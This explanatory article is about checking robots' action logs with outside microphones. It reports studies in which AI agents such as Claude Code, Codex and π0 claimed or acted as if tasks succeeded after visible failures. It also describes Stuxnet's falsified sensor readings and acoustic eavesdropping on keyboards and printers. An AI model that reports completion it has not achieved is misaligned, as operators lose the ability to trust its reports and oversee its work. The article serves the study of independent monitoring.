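# Using a robot's sound to check whether it did what its software reports

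## What a robot's log records and what an outside microphone adds

In acoustic verification, a microphone near the robot records the sound of its motors and joints, and a separate computer compares that sound with the movements the robot's software reports. The method grew out of research on eavesdropping. Security researchers first showed that the noise of keyboards and printers can reveal what people type and print. Others later used the sound of 3D printers to detect sabotage, and *WaveVerif* (Erdogan, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a small desktop robot arm.

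A robot's controller, the software and electronics that turn decisions into motor commands, usually also writes the action log, which lists the movements that the software commanded or reports having carried out. A separate check is needed because anyone who reads the log is relying on the controller for evidence about itself. How much this matters depends on what the entries record, and even a simple action produces several kinds of entry.

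### From the decision to the cup

Suppose a robot arm receives the instruction "pick up the cup". In many recent systems, a general-purpose AI model decides what to do and acts by calling tools, which are named functions provided by the robot's software. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen sets of these tools on 30 manipulation tasks. Some sets let the model call a ready-made "pick" routine, while others require it to specify a position for the hand or an angle for every joint. The choice changes how finely the log describes the same work. When Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code controlled the robot, the median attempt took 19 model replies with ready-made routines and 35 with joint angles.

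At this stage the software logs the call and its details. The entry normally matches what the model asked for, but the request may be based on the wrong location for the cup. On 100 test images, the vision software that Bai and colleagues gave their models found 93% of the objects and located them to within about 0.5 to 0.7 cm. If the arm were sent to get one of the 7% it missed, the entry would still look normal.

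The request then goes down through the controller. Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues divide the controller into four levels in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*: the task, the motion paths that carry it out, the detailed trajectories, and the servo level that drives the motors. The Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used open-source toolkit, has a standard message for the trajectory. Under ROS's *control_msgs/FollowJointTrajectory Action*, the controller reports the joints' desired position, their measured position and the difference between them. It returns "successful" if the joints end within a set tolerance of the final position, in the time allowed plus some leeway, without checking anything about the cup.

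A "successful" log entry doesn't always mean that the arm itself stopped where it was told to. The manual for ros2_control's *joint_trajectory_controller*, the arm controller for the current generation of ROS, gives an example with a goal tolerance of 0.03. For a rotating joint that is 0.03 radians, so a hand half a metre from the joint could be 1.5 cm off and still pass. According to ros2_control's *joint_trajectory_controller Namespace Reference*, the position tolerances default to zero, and the controller does not enforce a tolerance of zero. Unless somebody sets a tolerance, the controller reports success without checking where the joint stopped.

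The same controller also accepts trajectories through a channel that its manual describes as "fire-and-forget". If the arm strays too far from its path, the controller aborts the movement and holds the arm still, but it cannot notify the sender. This matters for AI control in particular because many learned policies, which are neural networks trained to produce movements directly, output short bursts of joint positions without speeds, and the controller's built-in smoothing for these bursts works only on the fire-and-forget channel. A program that uses this channel can log what it sent, but it needs a further query to record anything about what followed.

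The joint position measured at the motors is only a sensor reading. If the sensor is badly calibrated, or a belt slips between the sensor and the moving part, the reading can match the command even though the arm is somewhere else.

When the gripper closes, ROS's *GripperCommand* defines four things for it to report: the gap between the fingers, the force they exert, whether the gripper has stalled (it is pushing with full force and not moving), and whether it has reached the commanded gap. A cup between the fingers would likely cause a stall, but so would a spoon or a jammed mechanism. No field records whether the gripper is holding an object, or which one.

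The cup's new position does not appear in any of these messages. A person has to check it, or the model has to infer it from a camera image and declare the task finished. Researchers can avoid this problem in simulation because the simulator tracks every object's position, but a robot in a real kitchen has no such record. *RUIBench* scores each attempt from the recorded physical trajectory and withholds the verdict from the model. *From Language to Action* (2026) likewise separates success in the simulated world from the language model's own assessment of success. The two often differ, and Bai and colleagues found that models frequently declared success despite visible failures.

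### What the entries claim, and why they may be false

A log of this action can therefore carry three different claims:

- the software sent a command;
- the arm moved as commanded;
- the task succeeded, so that the cup is where it should be.

A completion claim is the controlling model's own statement that the task is done. A false completion occurs when the task has failed but the model either makes this claim or carries on as though it had succeeded.

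Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. The software may send a command to a motor that has lost power. An arm may follow its path to the millimetre but grasp nothing because the cup was somewhere else. A reported failure can also be misleading, since an arm that stops slightly outside its tolerance will log an error even though it may still be holding the cup. Bai and colleagues similarly concluded from their experiments that checking each action does not guarantee that the task succeeds.

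The cause of a false log entry determines what kind of check would help. In an honest error, every part works as designed but the entry is still wrong, for example because a model misreads an image or an installer leaves the tolerances at zero. In a malfunction, a part has failed, as when a sensor drifts, a gear strips or a cable comes loose. The software may also be compromised or deceptive. An intruder may have altered the controller to hide what the machine is doing, or the controlling model may report something that the information available to it shows is untrue. *A Realizable Framework for Intrusion Detection in Additive Manufacturing Systems*, by Liang and Beyah, describes how an attacker can change a 3D printer's built-in software so that the printer makes defective parts while reporting normal status.

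You can't tell from a false log entry why it is false. *RUIBench*, for example, counts false declarations of completion, but those counts are not evidence of an intention to deceive. For unintentional errors and most malfunctions, a second sensor on the robot may be enough, even if the robot's own software reads it. If the software is suspect, that sensor is of little use, because whatever writes the false entry may also be able to write a matching sensor reading.

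### Stuxnet

In the best-known case of a controlled machine giving false reports, malicious software called Stuxnet attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in the late 2000s. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, tubes whose rotors spin at very high speed to separate uranium isotopes. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs two separate attacks from the code.

The earlier attack raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. The code first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then played them in a loop throughout the attack. Operators in the control room saw these normal readings, and the automatic alarms received them too. The security company Symantec describes the replay the same way in *Stuxnet 0.5*, its analysis of that version.

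The later attack, on rotor speed, used a cruder method than the looped recording that many retellings attribute to it, a mistake Langner points out. The code suspended the controller's normal program, which would otherwise have refreshed the speed values in the controller's memory. The old values stayed there, so any monitoring program that read them would have shown a constant, normal speed. Meanwhile, the attack took rotors from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes, and about a month later down to 120 and back up over fifty minutes.

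It is uncertain how much damage this did. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes a major problem in one part of the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010, which directly affected at least 11 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges). But up to ten per cent of this type of centrifuge broke each year in ordinary use. Langner also calls the outcome unclear, because nobody outside knows how many controllers the software infected. There is much less doubt about the false readings, because the evidence for them is in the code.

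Langner also remarks that plant staff should at some point have been able to recognise the speed attack "just by the old ear drum", if they had taken off their protective headsets. At least 164 centrifuges slowing almost to a standstill and speeding up again would have noticeably changed the noise in the hall, whatever the screens showed. This is an engineer's judgement, not a measurement. A listener would probably have heard much less evidence of the pressure attack, which worked through valves and pressure sensors rather than the motors.

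### Sound as a side channel

The noise of those centrifuges was a side channel, meaning a physical by-product (such as sound, power draw or timing) that reveals what a device is doing. When the by-product is sound, it is usually called an acoustic emanation.

Robots make sound because no motor turns perfectly smoothly. The magnetic forces that turn the rotor also pull on the motor's housing and make it vibrate. The stepper motors in small robot arms, including the arm that Erdogan and colleagues recorded, advance in tiny jerks that come faster as the arm speeds up. Knocking gear teeth and rolling bearings add to the vibration, and the arm's frame carries it to surfaces large enough to set the air moving. The sound varies with the movement's speed and direction, since lifting an arm and swinging it sideways load the motors differently. Contact with other objects can also change the sound.

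Power draw and electromagnetic fields also reveal a robot's motion, but measuring them requires extra hardware or a connection to the robot's internal signals. Erdogan and colleagues prefer sound because a phone or tablet left nearby can record it without any change to the robot.

That separation makes the microphone useful when the robot's software is suspect. Erdogan and colleagues assume an attacker who has taken over the robot's operating system or other software and may be falsifying its sensor feedback. Here, a check is independent of the controller if the controller can neither write to the recording nor influence the program that checks it. Liang and Beyah describe monitoring systems for 3D printers as air-gapped, meaning no data connection links them to the printer. A microphone built into the robot would not be independent if its signal passed through the robot's software before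 reaching the checking program.

An outside microphone is only partly independent of the controller. The controller still drives the motors that make the sound, but it can't edit the recording afterwards. The check also requires a trustworthy statement of what the robot should have done. If an intruder changes the order from "pick up the cup" to "push the cup", and the robot carries out the new order and logs it accurately, the sound will match the log. Only a copy of the original order, kept outside the controller, would expose the change.

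### Precision, recall and false alarms

A check of this sort makes mistakes, and a single accuracy figure can hide the ones that matter. Suppose a log contains 200 entries for arm movements, of which 10 are false because the arm did not make the movement. A listening program raises an alarm whenever the sound does not fit the entry, with these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 false entries | 8 | 2 |
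| 190 true entries | 12 | 178 |

Recall is the share of false entries that the program finds, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right, 8 out of 20, or 40%. The false alarm rate is the share of true entries that set off an alarm, 12 out of 190, or about 6%. The program classifies 186 of the 200 entries correctly, or 93%. A program that never raised an alarm would classify 95% correctly but find none of the false entries.

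Precision also depends on how common false entries are. If only one entry in 200 were false, with the same recall and false alarm rate, roughly one alarm in seventeen would be correct. An operator who had to stop the robot for each alarm would soon be tempted to switch the check off.

Many experiments train a program to name the movement it hears instead of raising an alarm, so precision and recall apply to each movement separately. For upward movements, precision is the share of "upward" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of real upward movements that received the label. High figures show that the program can tell movements apart, but they don't directly measure whether a movement achieved its purpose. An arm that closes its fingers on a cup may run its motors in almost the same way as one that misses the cup by a few centimetres. The evidence therefore needs to show which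 of three kinds of log entry sound can test: that the software sent a command, that the arm moved, or that the task succeeded.

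## How AI-controlled robots report success after failure

AI models control robots in two main ways. One is through a vision-language-action model, a learned policy that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into motions. Many of these models, including π0, also take in readings of the robot's joint and gripper positions. After each short burst of movement, they take in new images and readings. Such a model never outputs a message that a task is done, so an observer has to infer from the arm's behavior, such as coming to rest, that the model is treating the task as finished.

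The other way is to put a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT in charge of the robot's tools. The model may call one tool at a time and look at the result before choosing the next, or write a short program that carries out several actions in a row. *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also describes a combination, in which a general-purpose model sets goals in words and a vision-language-action model produces the motions. A general-purpose model usually ends the task itself by calling a tool with a name such as "done". This call is its completion claim, and several research teams have compared such claims with what actually happened to the objects.

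### Completion claims after failed attempts

Bai and colleagues designed their 30 tasks to require more than picking things up and putting them down. The tasks include solving the Tower of Hanoi, finding a fake coin with a balance, loading toys onto a moving train and seating a graphics card in a motherboard. Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra attempted all 30 in simulation. Both agents received colour and depth images and the robot's joint and gripper readings, but not the simulator's data on where the objects were.

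An attempt ended only when the agent declared the task done, gave up, or ran out of turns or time, even if it had already reached the goal. The agent never saw the scoring program's result.

The published percentages fit 390 attempts per agent, one for each task with each of the 13 tool sets, and the counts in this table follow from them:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 390 | 390 |
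| Failed attempts | 117 | 110 |
| Failed attempts that ended in a completion claim | 96 (82.1%) | 78 (70.9%) |
| All completion claims | 369 | 358 |
| Share of completion claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |

Claude Code claimed success after about four in five of its failures, and about one in four of its success claims were false. The second figure is lower because most attempts succeeded, and the same arithmetic shows that both agents claimed success after every successful attempt. A success claim from Claude Code is therefore of little use to an operator, since it raises the chance that the task is done only from 70%, the agent's overall success rate, to 74%. The absence of a claim is much more informative, since none of the 21 attempts that ended without one had succeeded.

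The share of failures that are falsely claimed as successes can also rise while the number of false claims falls. With three of the tool sets, Claude Code failed in 38 of 90 attempts when it acted step by step and in 22 of 90 when it wrote programs. False claims of success fell from 27 to 19, but rose from 71.1% to 86.4% of failures.

The published claim rates cover only simulation. Bai and colleagues also ran 650 attempts at five tasks on a real arm, and a person judged the outcomes. Claude Code succeeded in 39.4% of its attempts and Codex in 56.9%, so the agents had many more failures to recognise or miss.

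Other tests give quite different rates for the same model. In *ICLWorld* (2026), where agents have to work out a task's rule from demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra declared the task done in 24% of its failed robot runs and gave up in the rest. *CodeActionBench* (2026) has agents control a robot by writing code and asks them to state, when they stop, whether they succeeded. Astra wrongly claimed success in 3 of 20 failed attempts, and two systems running Claude Opus models did so in 13 of 38 and 11 of 41. Some of the other failed attempts hit a budget limit before the agent could report, so they don't count as correct admissions of failure.

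The tests differ in their tasks, tools and instructions, and they don't show which of these differences matters. The 70.9% in the table is therefore a result for Codex on those tasks, not a fixed property of GPT-6 Astra.

Sharma and colleagues counted claims differently. They gave four models 22 long tasks in simulation, such as building a pyramid of cups or setting up a laboratory machine, and divided each task into subtasks. They recorded a wrong claim whenever an agent ended the attempt, or moved on to the next subtask, before the current one met its criteria. GPT-6 Astra did this on 24% of attempted subtasks and Claude Opus 5 on 39%, both using a 3D visual interface. These percentages are not comparable with the 82.1% and 70.9% above because they are shares of all attempted subtasks, including successful ones.

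Some of these claims may have been only slightly wrong. One task required a beam's sideways position to be within 0.6 mm of its target, which would be hard to judge from a camera image. Others were far from correct, such as when GPT-6 Astra described a crossbar as seated over its peg and "stable after release" in a trial where the part was never in place. The agents had been told that the declaration was final and that they should check the scene first.

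*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that agents that only use software also claim success after failing. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures on a set of everyday app tasks were false claims of success.

### Failures that the cameras showed

An agent might wrongly claim success because it cannot see the failure. To test this, Bai and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the instruction and the last camera images each agent had received before its claim, using a fresh context without the history of the attempt. This judge recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. It also accepted 95.4% and 98.7% of their true claims, respectively, so it was not simply rejecting everything. For Codex, the judge was the same model that had made the claims.

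The test covers 23 of the 30 tasks, leaving out six whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune, and one that neither agent solved. On those 23 tasks, Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without taking another look, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way.

In one attempt, Codex had to stand dominoes in a row so that a pendulum would topple them onto a bell. It reported that it had placed four upright dominoes in a chain, and added that one had fallen during handling. The judge saw the fallen domino in the final image and concluded that there was no longer a chain to topple.

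Vision-language-action models can also continue a task after a visible failure. *ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this for π0 on a real arm that had to pick up a cup and put it in a box. The researchers made the gripper close too early, near the cup, so that its reading matched a successful grasp while the cameras showed that the robot was not holding the cup. In 46 of 50 trials, π0 continued towards the box with an empty gripper, and in the other four it went back for the cup.

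Li and colleagues then blanked out the joint and gripper readings, leaving π0 with only the camera images. It now went back for the cup in 33 of 50 trials, which suggests that it had been relying on the gripper reading and largely ignoring the images. But removing the readings permanently would be a poor fix, because without them success in ordinary runs fell from 70% to 40%.

The 46 trials count as false completions even though π0 did not report success. The researchers set up the mismatch on purpose, so 46 in 50 is not the rate at which π0 fails in ordinary use. Their remedy adds a second model that uses camera images to describe what stage the task has reached. With it, average success on the real arm over five versions of two tasks rose from 62% to 88%. When the cup dropped on the way to the box, the robot completed the task in 8 of 10 trials instead of 4. These success rates don't show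 how many of the remaining failures were false completions.

Some models misreport even when they only have to look. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks in simulated houses. The models saw only the view from the robot's camera and received no message about whether an action had worked. They had to end each task with a report, which a program then compared with the true state of the house. In 125 of the tasks, the model only had to check an object's state, such as whether it was on or off, or open or closed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.4% on these, GPT-5.4 72.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 45.6%.

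Across all 1,000 tasks, 69.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts and 54.0% of GPT-5.4's ended in a false report, compared with 24.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models are older than the ones in *RUIBench*. Models also often failed to report success. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 attempts, but in 201 of them it kept acting until it ran out of steps and never reported anything. For a model like this, the lack of a success report is weak evidence that the task failed.

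### Checking each action

If agents overlook failures, the robot's software could check every action and tell them. Bai and colleagues added such checks after each grasp and each placement, using only the robot's own readings and camera measurements. The checks agreed with human labels for 97.3% of grasps and 80.0% of placements. They made little difference to the claims:

| | Failed attempts out of 60 | Failures that ended in a completion claim |
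|---|---|---|
| No checks | 16 | 14 (87.5%) |
| Agent receives a report of each failed action | 16 | 13 (81.2%) |
| Software also retries failed actions | 20 | 15 (75.0%) |

The percentages fall from row to row, but the number of false claims, calculated from the published figures, hardly changed. The last percentage is lower mainly because more attempts failed. With samples this small, differences of one or two attempts could easily be due to chance. Only 2 of 32 automatic corrections recovered a failed grasp.

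Some tasks fail because the results of several actions don't fit together. On the real arm, a program written by Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them, and the agent then declared the task complete. Checking whether each domino was standing where the program put it would not have revealed the problem.

Chen and colleagues also tested giving the models feedback after each step on whether an object was out of reach or the way was blocked. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of correctly reported successes rose by 13 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but its rate of correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points, and more of its attempts ran out of steps without a report. Such feedback seems to help models whose reports already follow what they see, because they reach the goal more often and then report it correctly.

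Making the agent better at a task does not necessarily reduce false claims of success. Sharma and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra study a recording of a successful attempt before it tried the same task. Its average score on five tasks rose from 53.5% to 73.0%, but it still failed and falsely declared success in 12 of 50 attempts, the same number as without the recording.

### Error or deception

None of these experiments tests whether a model meant to mislead anyone. The fresh judge's result comes closest. It shows that the images an agent had received were often enough to reveal the failure, but not that the agent had recognised the failure when it made the claim. The many steps that seemed to go well during the attempt may have led the agent to expect success, although Bai and colleagues did not test that explanation. Codex's remark about the fallen domino is some evidence against concealment,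 because it disclosed the fault in the report.

Chen and colleagues found that between 65% and 88% of false success reports, depending on the model, came when the robot had made no progress, meaning it had not moved closer to the target or changed anything relevant. They suggest that the model may have misjudged the situation, or that it may report success as a standard way to end an attempt, whatever the evidence. Their test cannot distinguish between these explanations, and neither involves an intent to deceive.

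π0 produced no statement that could be called honest or dishonest, and the experiment with the blanked-out readings is enough to explain what it did.

Showing intent would require a different kind of evidence. For example, a model might note in its reasoning that the task had failed and then report success, or its claims might change when it has reason to think that nobody will check them.

### Success claims and movement logs

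These false reports all concern the outcome of a task or the state of an object. None of the studies describes a false log of the robot's own movements.

Bai and colleagues were not looking for false movement logs. Their scoring program uses the recorded movements, without checking them, to determine whether the task succeeded. In simulation, the record is also unlikely to differ from the movement, because the simulator that moves the arm also records where it went, and a belt slips only if somebody programs it to. When the real arm could not complete a movement, the software stopped at the last point the arm could reach and returned "blocked". The absence of false movement logs from these experiments is therefore weak evidence about how often they occur elsewhere.

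In several of the cases, the low-level record was probably accurate and the model misinterpreted it. In the π0 experiment, the gripper did close and the arm did travel towards the box, so there was real movement for a microphone to confirm. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a similar example from their tests of ten models in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* An agent can approach a seat and issue a "sit" action without ending up seated, and a log entry for "sit" would still be an accurate record of the command.

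The closest case to a false record is in *From Language to Action*, where a wrong claim remains stored after the attempt that produced it. Four models controlled a simulated robot in a two-room home. They first had to put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf, then swap the mug and the cube. At the end of each attempt, the model filed a report that included whether it had succeeded, and the software stored the report in a memory the model could search in later attempts.

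DeepSeek V3.1 reported success after all 306 of its attempts at the swap, although about 75 of them failed. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also reported success after some of their failures. Claude Sonnet 4 did not fail in any of its 34 attempts at the two tasks, so it had no failures to misreport. Sometimes a model refused to start the swap, reporting that it had already finished.

The system did not correct stored reports, so a later search could return a failed attempt labeled "success". The researchers suspect that such entries made Qwen3 Coder slightly worse at the swap as its memory filled up, though the effect of memory across all the models was inconclusive. They propose that a person or a separate model check each report before the software stores it.

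## From keystrokes and printers to machine movements

Checking a robot's movement log against a sound recording works only if the sound reveals which movement the robot made. Most of the evidence on this comes from eavesdropping, which is much older than the published research. According to *Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Printers* (Backes, Dürmuth and colleagues, 2010), British intelligence listened to a mechanical cipher machine in the Egyptian embassy in 1956. Researchers have since studied keyboards, printers and milling machines, processing the sound in broadly the same way for each.

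### How a recording becomes an inference

In *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations*, Asonov and Agrawal (2004) measured the click of a single key at about 100 milliseconds. The click has two peaks, one when the finger presses the key and a weaker one when it releases the key, with near silence in between.

A microphone and sound card turn the click of a key into a list of numbers, each giving the air pressure at one instant. At the common rate of 44,100 readings a second, a click lasting a tenth of a second becomes 4,410 numbers. Two clicks of the same key never produce the same list, so a program can't identify the key by looking up the list and has to extract features that vary less from click to click.

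First the program cuts the recording into frames, stretches so short that the sound changes little within them. With 10-millisecond frames, the click becomes ten lists of 441 numbers. The press comes at the start and the release about 90 milliseconds later.

The program then computes a spectrum for each frame. A sum of pure tones of different pitch can reproduce any frame, and the spectrum lists how strong each tone must be. The spacing between tones is one divided by the frame's length, so a 10-millisecond frame gives tones 100 hertz (cycles per second) apart. The tones run up to half the recording rate, so the spectrum has about 220 values.

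Frame length is a compromise between timing and pitch. A 2-millisecond frame shows precisely when something happened, but the tones it can measure are 500 hertz apart, too far to separate two similar hums. A 200-millisecond frame can measure tones only 5 hertz apart, but it is too long to show exactly when a click happened. Short frames worked better for keyboards. Asonov and Agrawal improved recognition by several percentage points when they used only the 2 to 3 milliseconds in which the finger first touches the key.

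A spectrum still contains many details that vary from click to click, so many programs reduce it to a few summary numbers, called features. The simplest is energy, the sum of the squared pressure readings, which tracks loudness. The click's energy is high at the press, almost zero in the middle and moderate at the release.

The spectral centroid is the average frequency in the frame, with stronger tones counting for more. Suppose the key press contained only a tone at 1,000 hertz with a strength of 2 and tones at 2,000 and 4,000 hertz with a strength of 1 each. The centroid would be (2 × 1,000 + 2,000 + 4,000) ÷ 4, or 2,000 hertz. A duller sound would have a lower centroid.

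Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs, come from speech recognition and describe the overall shape of the spectrum. The program adds up the energy in a few dozen frequency bands spaced according to the mel scale, which, like human hearing, distinguishes low pitches more finely than high ones. The step from 1,000 to 2,000 hertz covers about 520 mels, but the step from 7,000 to 8,000 hertz covers only about 140. The program then takes the logarithm of each band's energy and applies a second transform, which condenses the bands into a dozen or so numbers. The first few describe broad features of the spectrum, such as whether low pitches dominate.

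The program has now reduced the key press from 441 readings to perhaps fifteen features. In the last step, it either compares them with stored features of known sounds and picks the closest match, or passes them to a classifier, a model trained on many labelled examples. For the click, the classifier would score each key and choose the one with the highest score.

This is usually closed-set classification, in which the classifier picks from a fixed list of known classes and has no option for "none of these". If somebody coughed near the microphone, the classifier would still output a key.

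### Keyboards

Asonov and Agrawal gave a small neural network the spectrum of each click instead of summary features. They trained it on 100 clicks of each of 30 keys, recorded from about half a metre away, and tested it on 300 new clicks. Its first choice was right for 79% of them, compared with about 3% for random guessing. For another 9%, the right key was its second or third choice.

The same experiments also tested the network from 15 metres away, using a parabolic microphone in a noisy hall. The only task at that distance was to tell two keys apart, which the network did as well as it had from close by. The experiments are sometimes remembered for this result, but it doesn't show that the network could have picked one key out of 30 at 15 metres.

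They also found out why the keys sound different. When they swapped two keys, the network labelled each by its new position. When they cut the keyboard's supporting plate so that each key sat on its own piece, the network could no longer tell the keys apart. Like a drum, the plate sounds different depending on where a key strikes it, so most of the information comes from the structure around the key rather than the key itself.

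This also limits how far the training carries over. On a second keyboard of the same type, the network's first choice was right for only 28% of clicks, and the right key was among its first four choices for 52%. Typing style mattered less, as long as the training clicks varied in force. A network trained on evenly struck keys did poorly on uneven typing, but one trained on varied clicks recognised other people's typing almost as well.

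The next advance was to use the statistics of English instead of clicks already labelled with their keys. Zhuang, Zhou and Tygar (2005), in *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations Revisited*, recovered up to 96% of typed characters from a ten-minute recording of someone typing English. Their program sorted similar clicks into groups, then used patterns such as how often one letter follows another to work out which key each group belonged to. Once trained, it also worked on random text, and its first 20 guesses included the right answer for 90% of random five-letter passwords.

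*SoK* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) surveys nearly fifty studies of acoustic side channels published up to 2024 and is the best guide to the state of the field in 2025. The highest rates it reports for keyboards, 90.8% to 100%, come from work by Tu and colleagues in 2023. The best rates have been above 90% for two decades, and the progress has been in achieving them under harder conditions. Liu and colleagues reached 94% in 2015 without relying on language patterns, by also measuring the tiny difference between a click's arrival times at a phone's two microphones. Tu and colleagues let people type freely and could still largely locate the keys when the typist's hands covered them.

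Some recognition rates remain lower. According to the survey, touch typing cut recognition to 56% in experiments by Halevi and colleagues, and recognition over Skype ranged from about 60% to 83%. Wang and colleagues think it is unfeasible to rank these methods fairly by their numbers, even for someone willing to rebuild them all.

### Dot-matrix printers

A dot-matrix printer forms letters by firing small needles at an inked ribbon, and it gets louder when more needles strike at once. The technology was old by 2010, but a survey that Backes and colleagues commissioned found that nearly 60% of doctors in Germany still used it.

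The team placed a microphone 10 cm from such a printer and recorded it printing four Wikipedia articles. The printer worked so fast that the sound of one letter ran into the next, so the program compared whole words with a stored collection of about 1,400. On sound alone, the closest match was the right word 63% of the time. A statistical model of English raised this to 70% by ruling out unlikely sequences like "such of the".

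Knowing the document's subject helped more. The program recognised 59.5% and 57.5% of the words in two living wills (documents that set out a patient's wishes about medical treatment) from sound alone. With a language model built from other living wills, it recognised 95.2% and 72.5%. Much of the often-quoted 95% therefore comes from knowing what such documents usually contain.

The team also tested what would stop the eavesdropping, using a shorter text and no language model:

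| Condition | Words recognised |
|---|---|
| Microphone close to the uncovered printer | 62% |
| Printer in a box made of acoustic foam | 51% |
| Printer's own foam-lined cover closed | 24% |
| Microphone 2 m away | 4% |
| Microphone 4 m away, behind a closed door | 0% |

At close range, the method worked despite ordinary noise. It recovered prescriptions for an invented patient in a real doctor's practice, at a busy time with people chatting in the waiting room. But it could recognise only words in its collection, so it could not recover passwords or PINs. The team found nothing usable in the sound of ink-jet and laser printers.

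### 3D printers and milling machines

The 3D printers in these studies melt a plastic thread and lay it down in layers. Separate stepper motors move the parts along the X and Y axes within a layer and along the Z axis from one layer to the next. The printer follows a list of movement instructions called G-code, so anyone who can work out the movements from the sound can also copy the object.

Rokka Chhetri (2016) describes the first of these attacks in *Novel Side-Channel Attack Model for Cyber-Physical Additive Manufacturing Systems*. He developed it with Mohammad Al Faruque's group at the University of California, Irvine. They placed a studio-quality recorder within 20 cm of the printer. Their program split the sound into 50-millisecond frames and used one set of models to identify which axis was moving and another to estimate its speed.

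On labelled test movements, the axis classifiers were right 98.9% to 99.9% of the time. When the printer made squares and triangles of various sizes at various speeds, average accuracy fell to 66.29%. Short and fast movements were the hardest to classify. The program then corrected its results using the facts that an axis keeps moving until the sound changes abruptly and that neighbouring layers usually have similar outlines. This raised average accuracy to the published 78.35%, with an average error of 17.82% in the length of each movement. For the outline of a door key, accuracy after correction was 92.54% and the average length error was 6.35%.

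Motor speed was much harder to estimate when two motors ran together. When only the X motor ran, the estimate was off by about 10 mm a minute on average, over speeds from 500 to 4,500 mm a minute. When both ran, the error was about 150 mm a minute for X and 314 for Y.

Song, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *My Smartphone Knows What You Print*, replaced the recorder with an ordinary phone. Its audio was enough to tell movement along the X axis from movement along the Y axis, but not left from right, because reversing a stepper motor only reverses the order in which its electromagnets switch on, which sounds much the same. They therefore also used the phone's magnetic sensor, which identified the direction correctly in 90.55% of frames for one axis and 93.98% for the other.

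With both sensors and the phone within 20 cm, the average error in the reconstructed outline was 5.87% for a square and 9.67% for a more complex design. The error is calculated by comparing each small step along the outline with the corresponding step in the original, so shifting the whole copy to one side adds no error. For the square, the error rose to 12.94% at 30 cm and 34.45% at 40 cm, probably in large part because magnetic fields weaken much faster with distance than sound does.

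Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that adding a magnetic sensor brings no fundamental improvement, since everything that drives the motor already affects its sound. That may be true in principle. Rokka Chhetri did recover the direction of movement from sound, because the vibrating parts grew slightly louder as they approached the recorder. But Song and colleagues' phone could not reliably pick up that difference, so in practice whether a magnetic sensor helps depends on the microphone and its position.

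Hojjati, Adhikari and colleagues (2016), in *Leave Your Phone at the Door*, also used phones and extended the attack to a computer-controlled milling machine, which cuts a part out of solid material. A person helped the software reconstruct the objects. For 3D-printed objects that the people doing the reconstruction had not seen, line lengths were on average accurate to within 1 mm and angles to within 1 degree.

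The accuracies in the survey's table are a poor basis for ranking these studies. The 78.35% listed for Al Faruque's group is for predicting the axis on printed objects, and the 90% to 94% for Song and colleagues is close to the results for single frames. The 100% for Hojjati and colleagues can't mean that the copies were exact, given the errors in length and angle.

### What carries over to robots

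Robots resemble 3D printers more than keyboards. Many small robot arms use the same kind of stepper motor as these printers, and their joints differ in load and mounting, as a printer's axes do. The same basic steps of dividing a recording into frames, extracting features and classifying them also apply to robots, and researchers have since used them to eavesdrop on robot arms.

The most useful frequencies depend on the task. Backes and colleagues found most of the information about printed words above 20,000 hertz, too high for humans to hear, and ignored lower frequencies partly to remove the noise of the moving print head. Checking a robot relies on the noise of its moving parts, so Rokka Chhetri kept the range from 100 to 20,000 hertz.

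Keystrokes are also separate events, so a program can find the start of each click and analyse it individually. A motor sounds for as long as it runs, and its pitch changes with its speed, so the same movement done faster produces a different spectrum. Wang and colleagues consider MFCCs poorly suited to this kind of sound. They report that Al Faruque's group raised its axis accuracy from 78% to 86% by using wavelets, which analyse high pitches in short windows and low pitches in longer ones.

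Overlapping motor sounds are likely to be a bigger problem for robots than for printers. An arm commonly moves several joints at once, and running just two motors together multiplied the speed errors on Rokka Chhetri's printer. Speed also matters. Song and colleagues' printer moved at 180 mm a minute while printing, so it travelled 0.6 mm in each 200-millisecond frame. A robot hand moving at half a metre a second would travel 10 cm in that time.

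A program also has nothing quite like English to help it correct errors when it identifies a robot's movements from sound. The movements follow rules, since a joint can't jump from one position to another and a gripper usually opens before it closes on something. A printer repeats nearly the same outline layer after layer, which gives a program many recordings of it, but an AI-controlled robot that clears a table may never make the same sequence of movements twice.

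A robot arm's upward and downward movements may be easier to tell apart by sound than a printer head's left and right movements. The printer head needs about the same effort in both directions, but gravity makes an arm harder to lift than to lower.

### What an eavesdropper needs and what a monitor needs

An eavesdropper can benefit from incomplete or uncertain results. Someone who recovers two-thirds of a document can usually guess what it is about, and a thief with 20 candidate passwords can try them all. But a monitor that checks a robot's log has to be right about each entry, and it must not raise an alarm when the log is accurate.

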